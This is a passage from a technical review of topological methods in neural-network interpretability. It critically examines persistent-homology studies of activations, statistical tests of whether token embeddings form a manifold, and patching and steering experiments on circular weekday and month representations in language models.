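The study covered four models of about 7 billion parameters and used 16 subsets of 500 prompts. In early layers, many loops appeared and soon vanished. Loops that formed in the middle layers lasted longest, and many new ones appeared suddenly in the last two or three layers. The pattern was similar for film reviews, general text, mathematics and code.

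This result is based on loops, but the construction guarantees many of them. The researchers chose four neighbours because that maximized the number of holes. With 500 points and four neighbours each, the graph has at least 1,000 edges, so it has at least 501 independent loops before any triangles are filled in, whatever the data. Only how many loops remain after filling and how long they last can be informative, and a loop tends to last while prompts keep the same neighbours. The main analysis does not include a simpler statistic, the share of neighbours that each prompt keeps from one layer to the next, or a comparison with random points.

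Gardinazzi and colleagues compared the method with simpler measures on the practical task of choosing layers to remove from a model with little loss of accuracy. The baselines were two established measures of similarity between layers, and both selected the same layers. Across 11 combinations of model and benchmark, removing the layers chosen by the topological method gave higher accuracy than the baselines in five, equal accuracy in three and lower in three.

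The topological choice had an average advantage of 0.9 percentage points, which came entirely from one case. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the pruned Mistral scored 53.2% with the topological choice and 38.2% with the baselines. Without that case, the topological choice was 0.5 points worse on average.

In a small demonstration, the researchers gave Mistral twelve prompts that differed only in the name of the month, and connected each activation to its two nearest neighbours. At the month token, a loop lasted from layer 5 to layer 14. Any graph in which every point has at least two neighbours contains a loop, although filled triangles can remove it, so the loop's persistence through ten layers is more informative than its existence.

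### Using pieces alone

*HOLE*, a visualization tool by Athreya and Rosen (2025, revised 2026), does not analyze loops. They acknowledge that this makes their analysis formally equivalent to single-linkage clustering. They add a choice of distances and linked displays that show how labelled inputs merge as the distance threshold grows.

In the main experiment, they gave an image classifier 200 CIFAR-10 images, 20 from each of ten classes, and clustered the activations by cosine distance. They used two scores:

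- Purity is the share of images that belong to the majority class of their cluster.
- Homogeneity is the share of images that lie in the largest group of their class within a single cluster.

At each layer, Athreya and Rosen chose the distance threshold that maximized 0.7 times purity plus 0.3 times homogeneity. If every image is its own cluster, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.05 (10/200), whereas a single cluster containing all the images has a purity of 0.1 and a homogeneity of 1.

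Homogeneity stayed at 0.05 to 0.07 through the first seven layers, reached 0.23 at layer 9, then jumped to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11. Purity never fell below 0.95. The network therefore gathers each class into a cluster only in its late layers. When the researchers stored the network's weights with 8 bits each, homogeneity at layer 10 fell from 0.71 to 0.61, while accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%.

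Strong noise in the images broke the clusters into fragments but seldom mixed the classes. The number of clusters at layer 11 rose from 33 to 128, and accuracy fell from 95.8% to 68.3%. Athreya and Rosen describe the fragmentation as an "accuracy-free indicator" of damage, but calculating it requires class labels, as does computing accuracy. The number of clusters also depends heavily on sample size. It was 23 for 250 images and 464 for 2,000, though accuracy was nearly the same.

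Athreya and Rosen write that they have not seen a case where loops helped to interpret a discriminative model (one that assigns inputs to categories). HOLE does not compute loops, so this is not a controlled comparison. The observation is still plausible, because the separation of classes depends on how the activations divide into connected pieces, and a loop within one class would not make that class harder to tell from the others.

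### Missing baselines

The four studies made different comparisons:

| Study | Points per barcode | Holes behind the main result | Simpler measurements compared | Random or shuffled control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gardinazzi and colleagues | 500 | Loops | Two layer-similarity measures, for pruning only | None in the main analysis |
| Fay and colleagues | 4,096 | Mainly pieces | Linear classifiers on single activations | Permuted neurons, for single prompts only |
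| Athreya and Rosen | 200 | Pieces | Accuracy of the network | None; repeated samples of images only |
| Malhotra and colleagues | 160 | Loops | Movement of the centre, variance, mean distance | Isotropic random points, reordered checkpoints |

None of the four papers reports a control with matched covariance, in which barcodes are computed in the same way for random points drawn from a Gaussian distribution with the same mean and covariance as the activations. If the random points gave the same barcode statistics, the covariance alone could explain them. The isotropic cloud cannot replace this control, because real activations vary much more in some directions than in others.

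Scale is even easier to check. One could divide the distances in each cloud by their mean before computing the barcode, or keep only statistics that do not depend on scale, such as the number of loops and the ratio of birth to death. If the classifier of poisoned inputs then lost its accuracy, it must have relied on the spacing of the points.

### The advocates' case and maps of features

Fay and colleagues argue that linear methods look for single directions and examine each activation in isolation, while a barcode describes the relations among many activations. They also regard barcodes as directly comparable across models because barcodes do not depend on the choice of coordinates. The first point is correct, but mean distances also describe relations between activations and are equally independent of rotation. The second point needs a qualification, because barcodes change with scale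 and one would have to normalize the size of the activations before comparing models.

A forum post, *Topological Data Analysis and Mechanistic Interpretability*, accepts that topology applied to the raw activations of language models yields limited insight. It proposes instead to map the features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that describes each activation as a combination of a few features from a long list. Many of these features respond to a recognizable kind of text, but the post argues that the list has no useful geometry. Geometry has helped in image networks, where the weights in the first two layers of the network VGG16 form a circle whose points correspond to detectors of light-to-dark gradients.

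To supply a geometry for language models, the researchers used commercial software from BluelightAI to build a Mapper-style graph of features from GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model. Each node is a group of features with similar directions, as measured by cosine similarity. They interpreted two regions of the graph by hand. In one, three successive groups respond to phrases such as "attributed to", "link" and "in conjunction with". They interpreted this as a progression towards more explicit relationships.

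The graph may well be convenient for browsing features, but the post gives no evidence that its shape matters. The post includes no graph of random or shuffled features for comparison. A plain list of each feature's nearest neighbours would also place related phrases together. A reader who knows that three groups are adjacent can easily find a progression in them.

A follow-up comment describes similar graphs built from the features' weight vectors. These revealed a large group of features that respond to the previous token, most of which automatically generated explanations had misdescribed. The commenter suggested that a single attention head (one of the components that move information between tokens) might produce or use them all, but had not checked. This lead is more testable, since switching off candidate heads and recording whether the features still respond would test whether one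 head produces them.

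## Statistical tests of whether token embeddings form a manifold

The studies in the previous section mostly used samples of activations, which depend on the prompts chosen. A model's token embeddings, however, are a fixed set, with exactly one for each entry in its vocabulary, and anyone with the weights can read all of them. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested whether the embeddings in four open models look like a sample from a manifold. They concluded that the embeddings do not, and predicted that prompts containing certain tokens will get less stable answers. If the conclusion is right, it affects much other work, because many methods for visualizing and explaining representations assume a manifold and will fit one to any data.

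### Words with several meanings as pinch points

The suspicion that word embeddings do not form a manifold predates the statistical test. Jakubowski, Gašić and Zibrowius (2020), in *Topology of Word Embeddings*, started from words such as "mole", whose vector should be close to those of "birthmark" and "counterspy", even though those two should not be close to each other. They supposed that meanings form a manifold, and that a word with several meanings glues several of its points together. The glued point is a singularity, because the space around it looks like several sheets that touch at one point.

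Removing the point reveals the difference. A disc without its centre is still one piece, but two discs glued at their centres fall apart into two. The number of pieces should therefore match the number of meanings. (This works only from dimension 2 upwards, since a line falls into two pieces wherever one cuts it.)

To score a word, Jakubowski and colleagues took its nearest neighbours, excluding the word itself, and kept only the direction from the word to each one. They used persistent homology to track how these directions merge into one piece as the distance threshold grows, then added up the lengths of the resulting bars. Using word vectors trained on a corpus of 65 million words, they reported that the score correlates well with the number of meanings a word has.

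However, the score adds up the lengths of the links that connect a word's neighbours rather than counting the pieces they form. If ten neighbours form two tight groups on opposite sides of the word, eight of the nine links have a length of almost 0 and one has a length of 2, for a total of about 2. If the ten neighbours instead lie in perpendicular directions, all nine links have length √2 and the total is 12.7, although the neighbours do not form groups. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect how widely a word's neighbours scatter.

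Jakubowski and colleagues used only static embeddings, which have one vector per word, because they expected the effect to be weaker in models that compute a new vector for each context. A language model's token embeddings are static in the same sense.

### Dimension from counting neighbours

Robinson's group looks for singularities by counting how many tokens lie within a given distance of each token. In a flat space of dimension d, a ball of radius r has a volume proportional to r^d. If the tokens are spread evenly, the number N(r) of tokens within distance r of a given token is also proportional to r^d, so

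log N(r) = constant + d log r.

Doubling the radius around a point doubles the number of neighboring points within it on a curve and quadruples that number on a surface. On a plot of count against radius with logarithmic axes, this growth is a straight line whose slope is the dimension. For the token "#" in GPT-2, the slope is about 53.

Robinson, Dey and Sweet (2024), in *The structure of the token space for large language models*, had already plotted such curves for GPT-2, Mistral-7B and Llemma-7B, a model for mathematics. They found knees where the slope changes, and concluded that the tokens lie on a stratified manifold, a space assembled from manifolds of different dimensions, such as a plane with a line through it. Lee et al. (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, also found that tokens have a range of local dimensions, using their own measure.

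The estimates depend heavily on the range of radii. In the 2024 study, the median dimension for Llemma's non-numeric tokens was 10.5. The 2025 study gives two medians for the same model, 11 at larger radii and 4,096 at smaller ones, which is the number of coordinates in each vector. An estimate of 4,096 means that the number of tokens within a given radius doubles when the radius grows by 0.017%, so a token's nearest neighbours all lie at almost the same distance from it. Random vectors in thousands of dimensions behave in much the same way.

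The 2024 study also estimated curvature from how the plots bend, and found it strongly negative in all three models. The formula holds for distances measured along the surface, but Robinson and colleagues used straight-line distances. A circle of radius 1 has no intrinsic curvature, yet with straight-line distances its plot bends upwards and the formula gives about −0.75. Some of the negative curvature the study found may therefore come from how the surface bends within the surrounding space.

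### Reach, fiber bundles and the three tests

A curved manifold looks flat only at short distances, so the slope needs to be constant only there. Robinson and colleagues treat a small reach as a sign of high curvature and use the reach as the upper limit on these distances, so only slope changes at radii below it count against the hypothesis. The reach also sets the sampling density in the theorems of Niyogi and co-workers.

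They also test a weaker hypothesis that allows two spatial scales. They define a fiber bundle as a manifold T, which may have a boundary, together with a smooth map p from T onto another manifold S, called the base. The matrix of first derivatives of p must have rank dim S at every point of T. A fiber is the set of all points in T that p sends to the same base point.

In a long strip of width 2, for example, the base is the long direction and the fibers are the short segments across it. Around a token in the middle of the strip, the number of tokens within distance r grows as r² until r = 1, after which the slope on a log-log plot falls from 2 towards 1. In general, the slope should start at the dimension of the total space T and fall to the dimension of the base S. According to the paper's Theorem 1, it can never rise.

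This leads to three tests for each token, all at a significance level of 0.001. Any significant change in slope rejects the manifold hypothesis. A significant increase also rejects the fiber bundle hypothesis, with separate tests at smaller and larger radii. For example, the curve for "¢" in GPT-2 has one change, at a distance of about 3.9, and it is compatible with a fiber bundle. The curve for "$" has changes at 3.8 and 4.0, and the second is an increase. (These two tokens only illustrate the method, because their p-values are above 0.001.)

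| Model | Tokens | Reject manifold | Share of vocabulary | Reject fiber bundle, smaller radius | Reject fiber bundle, larger radius | Median dimension, smaller and larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 0.14% | 12 | 7 | 389 and 14 |
| Llemma-7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0.10% | 0 | 1 | 4,096 and 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 32,016 | 40 | 0.12% | 1 | 2 | 48 and 6 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0.11% | 0 | 0 | 108 and 5 |

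A manifold must look flat around every point, so a single true singularity is enough for the paper's argument, and the small shares are not a problem in themselves. But the strip in the example would also fail the manifold test, even though a strip is a manifold with boundary. Only the 23 rejections of the fiber bundle hypothesis could be evidence against the wider class that includes manifolds with boundary, and none of them are in Pythia.

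### How many rejections would chance produce?

A test at the 0.001 level rejects a true hypothesis about once in a thousand tries. If every token in all four models satisfied the manifold hypothesis, we would expect about 50 rejections in GPT-2, 32 each in Llemma and Mistral, and 50 in Pythia. The observed counts are 68 in GPT-2, 33 in Llemma, 40 in Mistral and 54 in Pythia, or 195 in total against an expected 165.

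Robinson and colleagues describe the smallest p-value for each model as accounting for multiple testing. If all the p-values they list are already corrected for the size of the vocabulary, the 195 rejections stand. That is doubtful, because the p-values are distributed much as uncorrected ones would be. When the hypothesis being tested is true, uncorrected p-values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about 25, 16, 16 and 25 p-values in the four lists should fall between 0.0005 and 0.001 by chance. The actual counts are 24, 5, 16 and 21.

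The smallest p-values are stronger evidence. Seven tokens still have p-values below 0.05 after a Bonferroni correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests: "Xan" and "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure", "agu" and a Cyrillic token in Llemma, "CV" in Mistral, and "psychotic" in Pythia. The claim therefore still has support in every model, but from only one to three tokens in each. Of the 23 fiber bundle rejections, only the one for "Xan" remains significant after the correction.

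Even this assumes the p-values are accurate. Neighbouring points on the curve share nearly all their tokens, since the count within radius 4.0 includes everything within 3.9. Treating the points as independent would therefore make the p-values too small.

Llemma and Mistral have the same vocabulary, so comparing their rejected tokens provides an informal check. Apart from Cyrillic characters, which the lists do not identify individually, no token appears in both lists. Robinson and colleagues attribute such differences to training. This is possible, but rejections that occurred by chance would also rarely overlap. Lee et al. found that the local geometry of tokens is similar across language models, which is some evidence against the training explanation.

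Robinson and colleagues also connect the rejections to words with several meanings. They mention "affect", "monitor" and "wins", as well as the fragment "aunder", which forms part of "launder", a word that can apply to clothes or money. The same lists also contain "laughable", "donor" and "Malaysian". Many ordinary words have more than one meaning, so testing the connection would require comparing how often rejected tokens and other tokens have several meanings, but the paper only gives examples.

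### Smooth surfaces on which the slope changes

Suppose that a change in slope is real. It could still come from something other than a singularity, as we can see by calculating the slope for a few flat surfaces:

| Surface around the token | Slope nearby | Slope farther out |
|---|---|---|
| Plane with tokens spread evenly | 2 | 2 |
| The same plane with a parallel layer 0.2 away | 2 up to radius 0.2 | 4 just beyond 0.2, 2.3 at 0.4 |
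| Plane with ten times as many tokens per unit area within distance 1 | 2 up to radius 1 | 0.2 just beyond 1, 1.8 at 10 |
| Half of a plane, with the token at distance 1 from the edge | 2 up to radius 1 | 1.6 at 1.6, 1.9 at 10 |

None of these surfaces has a singularity, yet in the last three the slope rises somewhere, which is supposed to rule out a fiber bundle. The half-plane even has infinite reach. The slope can rise because Theorem 1 applies in the limit of small radii and gives only an upper bound on the count, so it doesn't imply that the slope falls over the distances in real data.

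Uneven density is probably the most serious of these problems for a vocabulary. Both the 2024 study and the test rely on counts as a proxy for volume. But similar tokens, such as numbers or names, often form clusters, and a dense cluster on a flat plane produces the same kind of fall and rise that the test is designed to detect.

In the parallel-layer example, the reach is at most 0.1, so the change at 0.2 should not count. But excluding that change requires knowing the reach, which Robinson and colleagues set by looking at the plots for a random sample of tokens. They acknowledge that the reach is difficult to estimate, and that if the true value is smaller than the one they chose, a manifold could still fit the data but would have high curvature. However, a manifold with a small reach need not have high curvature, since two parallel layers can be completely flat.

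At a true pinch, two planes meet at a single point, as perpendicular planes can in four dimensions. For a token on the first plane at distance 0.2 from the pinch, a point on the second plane at distance s from the pinch is √(0.04 + s²) away. The same formula gives the distance to a point on the parallel layer if s is measured from the spot directly opposite the token. The curves for the pinch and the parallel layer are therefore identical at every radius, so no test based on them can distinguish a singularity from two layers that come close without touching.

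At the pinch itself, the count is twice that of a single plane at every radius, so the slope is always 2 and the test does not detect the pinch. If words with several meanings do lie at such points, the test would miss them and flag their neighbours instead. Removing the point and counting the remaining pieces would in principle detect the pinch, because this method uses homology. Robinson and colleagues compute slopes, not homology or cohomology.

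Because the vocabulary is finite, a smooth curve can pass through all the token embeddings, and the set of embeddings is itself a manifold of dimension 0. The tests can therefore only show that the tokens are an unlikely sample from a manifold with a certain reach and a fairly even spread of tokens. This is a useful result about the models, but it is weaker than the claim in the paper's title.

### Does context remove singularities?

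A language model reads sequences of tokens. Sequences of w tokens form the space T^w, where T is the token space. Robinson and colleagues argue that increasing w does not permanently remove singularities, using their Lemma 1, which states that if X and X × Y are manifolds, so is Y.

With X = T^(w−1) and Y = T, the lemma implies that if T is not a manifold, T^(w−1) and T^w cannot both be manifolds. So at most every other sequence length could give a manifold.

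The lemma is false as stated. In the 1950s, the topologist R. H. Bing constructed the dogbone space by shrinking certain arcs in three-dimensional space to points. The result is not a manifold, but its product with a line is ordinary four-dimensional space. If X is the line and Y is the dogbone space, the lemma's conditions hold but its conclusion fails. The error in the proof is calling the projection from X × Y to Y a submersion, a term that only makes sense if Y is already a smooth manifold.

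The lemma fails even for powers of a single space, the only case the argument needs. Kyung Whan Kwun showed in 1964 that if we shrink any one arc in three-dimensional space to a point, the product of the resulting space with itself is ordinary six-dimensional space. For some wildly tangled arcs, the resulting space is not a manifold. If T were such a space, T^w would still be a manifold for every context length w of two or more tokens.

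A smooth version of the lemma does hold. If X and X × Y are smooth manifolds inside Euclidean spaces, then Y is one too. From any point (x, y), we can move in every direction of X while y stays fixed, so the projection onto X has full rank. By the implicit function theorem, the points that project to any given x then form a smooth manifold, which is a copy of Y.

For sequences of tokens, smoothness gives a stronger result than the one in the paper. If T^w is a smooth manifold for any w, then T must be one too. Moving every token one place along, and the last to the front, is a linear map that takes T^w to itself. The sequences it leaves unchanged repeat a single token w times, and they form a copy of T. Since the fixed points of such a symmetry on a smooth manifold form a smooth manifold, T is smooth whenever T^w is.

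This makes the argument work for smooth manifolds, but it also counts corners as failures, even though a shape with corners, such as the outline of a square, can be a topological manifold. The conclusion holds without assuming smoothness when the dimension of T changes abruptly. If T has a one-dimensional part and a two-dimensional part, T^w has parts of dimension w and 2w, so it cannot be a manifold of one fixed dimension.

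### Do singularities reach the output?

Theorem 2 concerns the model's output. Suppose T lies inside a manifold Z of dimension d, each token vector has ℓ coordinates, the context has w tokens, and we collect m tokens of output. If

m > 2wd/ℓ and m ≤ w,

then for a generic transformer, the map from token sequences to outputs is a topological embedding. This means that different sequences give different outputs and that the outputs form a faithful copy of T^w, including its singularities.

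The factor of 2 comes from general position. Two curves that cross in a plane still cross after a small nudge, but in three dimensions almost any nudge separates them. Similarly, a generic map of an n-dimensional space has no crossings if the target has more than 2n dimensions. Here the space of sequences has dimension wd and the m output tokens supply mℓ numbers, so the condition is mℓ > 2wd.

For Mistral-7B, Robinson and colleagues use a context length of w = 4,096, ℓ = 4,096 and the median smaller-radius dimension d = 48. The bound is 2 × 4,096 × 48 / 4,096 = 96, so 97 output tokens are enough, which fits within the context. Pythia needs 217 and also passes. GPT-2 would need 1,038 tokens with a context of 1,024, and Llemma 8,193 with a context of 4,096, so both fail. With the larger-radius medians, all four models pass. A suitable number of output tokens exists whenever 2d is less than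 ℓ, so context length does not affect which models pass.

The median is the wrong number to use, because Z has to contain every token and not just half of them. A quarter of Mistral's tokens have an estimated dimension above 220, and 220 would already require 441 output tokens. That would still be acceptable, but the relevant figure is the largest dimension, or more. (Two crossing lines are one-dimensional, but a manifold that contains them both needs at least two dimensions.)

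The theorem also assumes that we record ℓ numbers for each output token, in effect detailed probabilities for the next token. If we recorded only the three highest probabilities at each position, then by the same calculation we would need more than 131,072 output tokens from Mistral, far more than its context can hold.

"Generic" here means holding for almost all smooth functions. A transformer with a fixed architecture can compute only a small subset of smooth functions, and a generic property may fail for every function in that subset. The theorem therefore makes persistence plausible for Mistral, but does not prove it for that model or for transformers in general.

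Singularities also do not imply unstable answers. An embedding is continuous, so sufficiently small changes in the input cause small changes in the output. The identity map on two crossing lines preserves the singularity where they cross without changing any distances. Conversely, multiplying every number on a line by 1,000 makes small differences large, though neither the input nor the output has a singularity. A model's sensitivity depends on how much its layers stretch distances, which neither the slope test nor Theorem 2 measures.

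### Predicted instability and structured prompts

Robinson and colleagues presented the work at NeurIPS 2025. The abstract still includes the prediction that if two prompts have the same meaning and only one contains a flagged token, the response to that prompt will probably be less stable. The paper reports no test of this on model outputs and leaves the effect on responses to future experiments.

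The closest experiment studied Llemma's token space through the model's responses. In *Probing the topology of the space of tokens with structured prompts*, Robinson, Dey and Kushner (2025) proved the embedding theorem on which Theorem 2 relies and applied it to Llemma. They gave the model each of its 32,016 tokens as a separate query and cleared the context in between. In the main version, they recorded the three highest probabilities at each of 30 positions in the response, which gave every token 90 new coordinates, and estimated local dimension from these coordinates.

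The theorem requires more than 2d coordinates. Robinson and colleagues took d to be at most 28, twice the largest dimension they attributed to any part of Llemma's token space, so 90 coordinates were enough. But this value describes only the structure at larger radii. At smaller radii, the manifold study's median dimension for the same model is 4,096, which would make 90 coordinates too few. The structured-prompt study treats the small-scale structure as mostly noise. That is reasonable, but a singularity seen at small radii might then be noise too.

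In a sample of 100 random tokens and 100 tokens of known low dimension, dimension estimates from the responses reproduced the difference between the two groups. These estimates were more scattered than those from the embeddings and biased towards a typical value of about 10. Across the whole vocabulary, they matched the larger-radius dimension better than the smaller-radius one. The responses therefore carry information about the geometry of the token embeddings. According to the theorem, a generic smooth function would also preserve dimension, so repeating the experiment on an untrained model would help show whether training matters.

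The experiment did not recover the singularities. The curves from Llemma's embeddings have corners, which the researchers interpret as boundaries between parts of different dimension, but such boundaries were not clearly visible in the curves from its responses. They checked only that dimension was preserved and left other topological features for later work.

A direct test of the prediction would use pairs of prompts with the same meaning, one with a flagged token and one with an unflagged token of similar frequency and length. It would compare how much the answers vary when each prompt is repeated or slightly reworded. Frequency needs to be matched because a model has had less opportunity to learn a rare token's vector, which could make the model's answers erratic regardless of the shape of the token space.

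## Intervention tests of circular representations in language models

The best-known hole in a language model is the circle of weekdays, where the average activations for the seven days lie around a loop in calendar order. Several groups have moved activations around this loop and measured how the model's output changes, but nobody has directly tested whether singularities among token embeddings affect a model's answers.

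The results bear on whether the circle is present, whether it is continuous, and whether the model uses it. The circle is present if the activations for the days form a loop in the right order. It is continuous if positions between the days also represent something, such as late Monday evening. The model uses it if its answers depend on where an activation lies on the circle.

### Seven points and their loop

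If the seven days of the week are points evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, neighbours are 0.87 apart, points two steps apart are 1.56 apart, and points three steps apart are 1.95 apart. In the Vietoris-Rips complex, the seven sides appear at a distance of 0.87 and form a loop. At 1.56, every three consecutive points span a filled triangle, but these triangles form a closed strip that leaves the middle open, so the loop remains. It disappears at 1.95, when every point connects to every other.

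This bar is long, with a death 2.25 times its birth, well above the ratio of √2 that guarantees a hole in the union of balls. It also dies later than the loop of a densely sampled circle, which dies at 1.73. But the data include only one average activation per day, so the barcode is the same whether the model has seven separate states or a continuous ring from which we took seven samples.

More activations would only partly help. If they all lay close to the seven corners, the loop would still be born near 0.87, whereas activations spread around the whole ring would give a loop born near 0. But gaps between the corners might only reflect the choice of prompts, since English has no word for a point between Monday and Tuesday. Even if some prompts filled the gaps, the barcode would not show whether the model uses those positions to represent times, uncertainty about the day, or nothing.

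### Finding the circle and patching it

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, searched for representations without specifying a concept in advance. They grouped sparse autoencoder features with similar directions and reconstructed each activation from one group at a time. Plots of the reconstructions showed weekdays and months in order around circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and the years of the 20th century around a circle in GPT-2.

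Engels and colleagues also scored 1,000 groups from GPT-2 by a statistical criterion. A group scores highly if no rotation of its points splits them into either two independent coordinates or two features that never occur together. Weekdays ranked 9th, years 15th and months 28th. The criterion does not use homology, and the circles were visible only in a suitable projection. The direction of greatest variance usually measured how strongly the features were active, so they describe the full shape as a cone. A cone that includes its tip has no loop, so counting the loop requires first removing the variation in strength.

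To test whether models use their circular representations of weekdays and months for arithmetic, Engels et al. wrote 49 prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and 144 similar prompts about months. Mistral 7B answered 31 of the weekday prompts and 125 of the month prompts correctly, and Llama 3 8B answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 answered 8 and 10, close to the 7 and 12 expected from guessing. GPT-2 has both circles but cannot do the arithmetic, so a model can have a circle without using it for this task.

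For Mistral and Llama, Engels and colleagues used activation patching, which replaces part of an activation during one run and lets the model finish its computation. The procedure for weekdays was as follows:

1. Reduce the activations at the weekday token to their five directions of greatest variance.
2. Fit a linear map from these five numbers to a circle, with day α at the point (cos 2πα/7, sin 2πα/7).
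3. Move the activation to the point for a different day, and set everything outside this plane to its average over all prompts.
4. Measure how far the answer for the new day overtakes the original answer in the model's output scores.

In early layers, moving the point on the circle to another day's position had almost the same effect as replacing the whole activation with one from a prompt about that day. The effect faded around layers 15 to 17, where the model copies the day to the last token of the prompt.

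The fitted map is quite flexible. After centring, the averages for seven days impose six independent conditions on each coordinate, and the map has five adjustable numbers to meet them. If all five directions carried information about the day, a map fitted to the days in a random order would still explain about 5/6 of the target's variance on average. For twelve months the figure is 5/11, or 45%. The circle does not depend on this flexibility, because it also appears in the two directions of greatest variance, which the method finds without using the labels. But the patching results would be easier to interpret alongside results for a scrambled order.

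Another experiment avoided most of this flexibility by using the plane found through the autoencoder features. At layer 8 of Mistral, patching in this plane put the new answer ahead by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the plane from the original procedure. When the researchers applied both layer-8 maps at layer 6, the feature-based map still gave a lead of 2.32, while the map from the original procedure had almost no effect.

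These experiments show that the plane encodes the day of the week. They are weaker evidence that the circular arrangement matters, since seven points in any other order could also identify seven days. Engels and colleagues moved the activation in Mistral to positions throughout the disc and beyond it, and found that the top answer depended on the angle. However, they recorded only the top answer, which divides the disc into sectors but can't show whether positions within a sector differ in meaning.

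Engels and colleagues observed that the circles they had found had nothing between adjacent days or months. To examine whether the circles were continuous, they gave Mistral phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday". The activations for the early version lay closer to Sunday and those for the late version closer to Tuesday. They took this as evidence that the circle represents time as continuous, but they only plotted the activations and did not test whether the shifts affected the output.

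### Steering along a fitted curve

Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, tested positions between the days of the week. They gave Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and averaged the activations at layer 28 of 32 over all questions with the same answer. They then drew a smooth closed curve, a cubic spline, through the seven averages in calendar order.

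Wurgaft and colleagues fitted a second curve to the model's outputs. Each output is a list of eight probabilities, one for each day and one for all other tokens. The model gives most of the probability to one day and spreads much of the rest over its neighbours, so the outputs also form a loop. Distances along the two curves had a correlation of 0.99 for weekdays and 0.89 for months.

This correlation is less informative than it looks, because the researchers supplied the order in which both curves visit the days. If the seven averages were all equally far apart in both spaces, neither space would contain a circle. A spline through them in calendar order would still have seven arcs of equal length, so distance along it would count the days and the correlation would be 1. Straight-line distance between activations is more informative because it does not depend on the chosen order. Its correlation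 with distance along the output curve was 0.89 for weekdays (a perfect heptagon would give 0.99) and only 0.53 for months.

Wurgaft and colleagues compared two routes from one day to another, each with 50 steps. Linear steering follows a straight line between the two days' average activations, and manifold steering follows the curve. On a unit circle, the straight line from Monday to Thursday passes within 0.22 of the centre, where it is far from every day. With linear steering, probability jumped between days that are not adjacent, which they call teleportation. With manifold steering, it moved from Monday to Tuesday, Wednesday and Thursday in turn.

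They measured how far the outputs strayed from the fitted output curve, accumulated over the route. In the table, lower is better:

| Concept | Along the curve | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce outputs along the output curve, and compared these with the activation curve. For weekdays, the activation curve's agreement with the activations they found was 0.77, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. This is good evidence that the curve is a better guide for steering than a straight line. Unlike the distance correlation, this test involves the model's own computation.

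The benefit of steering along the curve from Monday to Thursday is weaker evidence for a continuous ring, because the curve passes exactly through the averages for Tuesday and Wednesday, where natural outputs would be expected anyway. A route made of straight segments from each day to the next would pass through the same averages without any curvature. If the seven averages formed a regular heptagon, these segments would always stay at least 0.90 of the radius from the centre, so the two routes would be nearly the same. Comparing them would show how much of the benefit comes from the curve between the days.

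### Steps between the days

Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, tested those intermediate positions directly and concluded that the model has seven discrete states arranged in a circle. The ordered circle itself is not in dispute. Gupta and colleagues built their rings the same way as Wurgaft and colleagues and checked that the shortest round trip through the seven averages follows the calendar. Random points would pass this check about once in 360 tries, because seven points allow 360 different round trips, ignoring direction.

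Their main experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and ordinary sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train." They changed the activation at the weekday token in layer 2, close to the input, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence in layer 28. Unlike the arithmetic questions, these sentences don't force the model to name a day. Weekdays receive only 2% of the next-token probability after the sentences, compared with 74% after the questions.

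When Gupta and colleagues moved the activation around the ring at constant speed, the output changed in steps, hardly changing near each day and changing rapidly between days. They repeated this with the arithmetic questions from the earlier study and again found steps when they steered the weekday token at layer 2. Steering the answer position at layer 28 gave a smooth change, as Wurgaft and colleagues had reported. Gupta and colleagues attribute the difference to how much computation follows the intervention. A late activation translates almost directly into output scores, so a point halfway between two days gives both days similar scores, even if no ordinary input produces that point. After an early change, the remaining layers can amplify some differences and suppress others.

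Gupta and colleagues also measured local sensitivity, which is how much a tiny change at layer 2 alters the activation at layer 28. They computed it from the Jacobian, the matrix of rates of change between the two activations. Over the ring and its surroundings, sensitivity had seven minima, one at each day, and the low regions continued outward beyond the ring as spokes. Earlier work had found that activations from ordinary inputs tend to lie in regions of low sensitivity, so they interpret the minima as seven natural states and the ridges between them as unnatural.

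The strength of the pattern depends on the model and on the direction of the tiny change. The table shows how many times more sensitive the later activation is between the days than at them:

| Direction of the change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B | GPT-2 XL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| A random direction outside the ring's space | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
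| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

The map of seven minima combines all directions, so in Llama its ridges are only about 12% higher than its valleys. The large differences are along the ring, and GPT-2 XL has no others.

The steps may come from the names of the days, which are discrete. To test this, Gupta and colleagues removed the 14 weekday tokens (each name with and without a leading space) from the output. The overall signal became much smaller, but the seven peaks remained. Sets of randomly chosen tokens showed the same pattern, and the tokens that followed it most closely were unrelated to weekdays. The names of the days therefore account for a substantial part of the effect, though not all of it.

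A step-like response is also consistent with a continuous clock. If the ring encoded time continuously, moving from Monday noon to Tuesday noon would change the name of the day only once, at midnight. A test that distinguishes seven separate states from a clock would have to check whether the positions in between carry any information about the hour.

### Hours, doubt and ordinary text

Gupta and colleagues looked for time-of-day information in the ring of weekday activations, using clock times in prompts of the form "It was {time} on {day}." The time affected the activations, but 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the plane of the ring. Within the plane, early hours moved an activation towards the previous day and late hours towards the next, as Engels and colleagues had found with "very early" and "very late". The largest shift was 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were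 44 to 60 degrees apart. If a full turn stood for a week, 6.3 degrees would correspond to about three hours, but a day starts and ends twelve hours from noon. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved activations by similar amounts.

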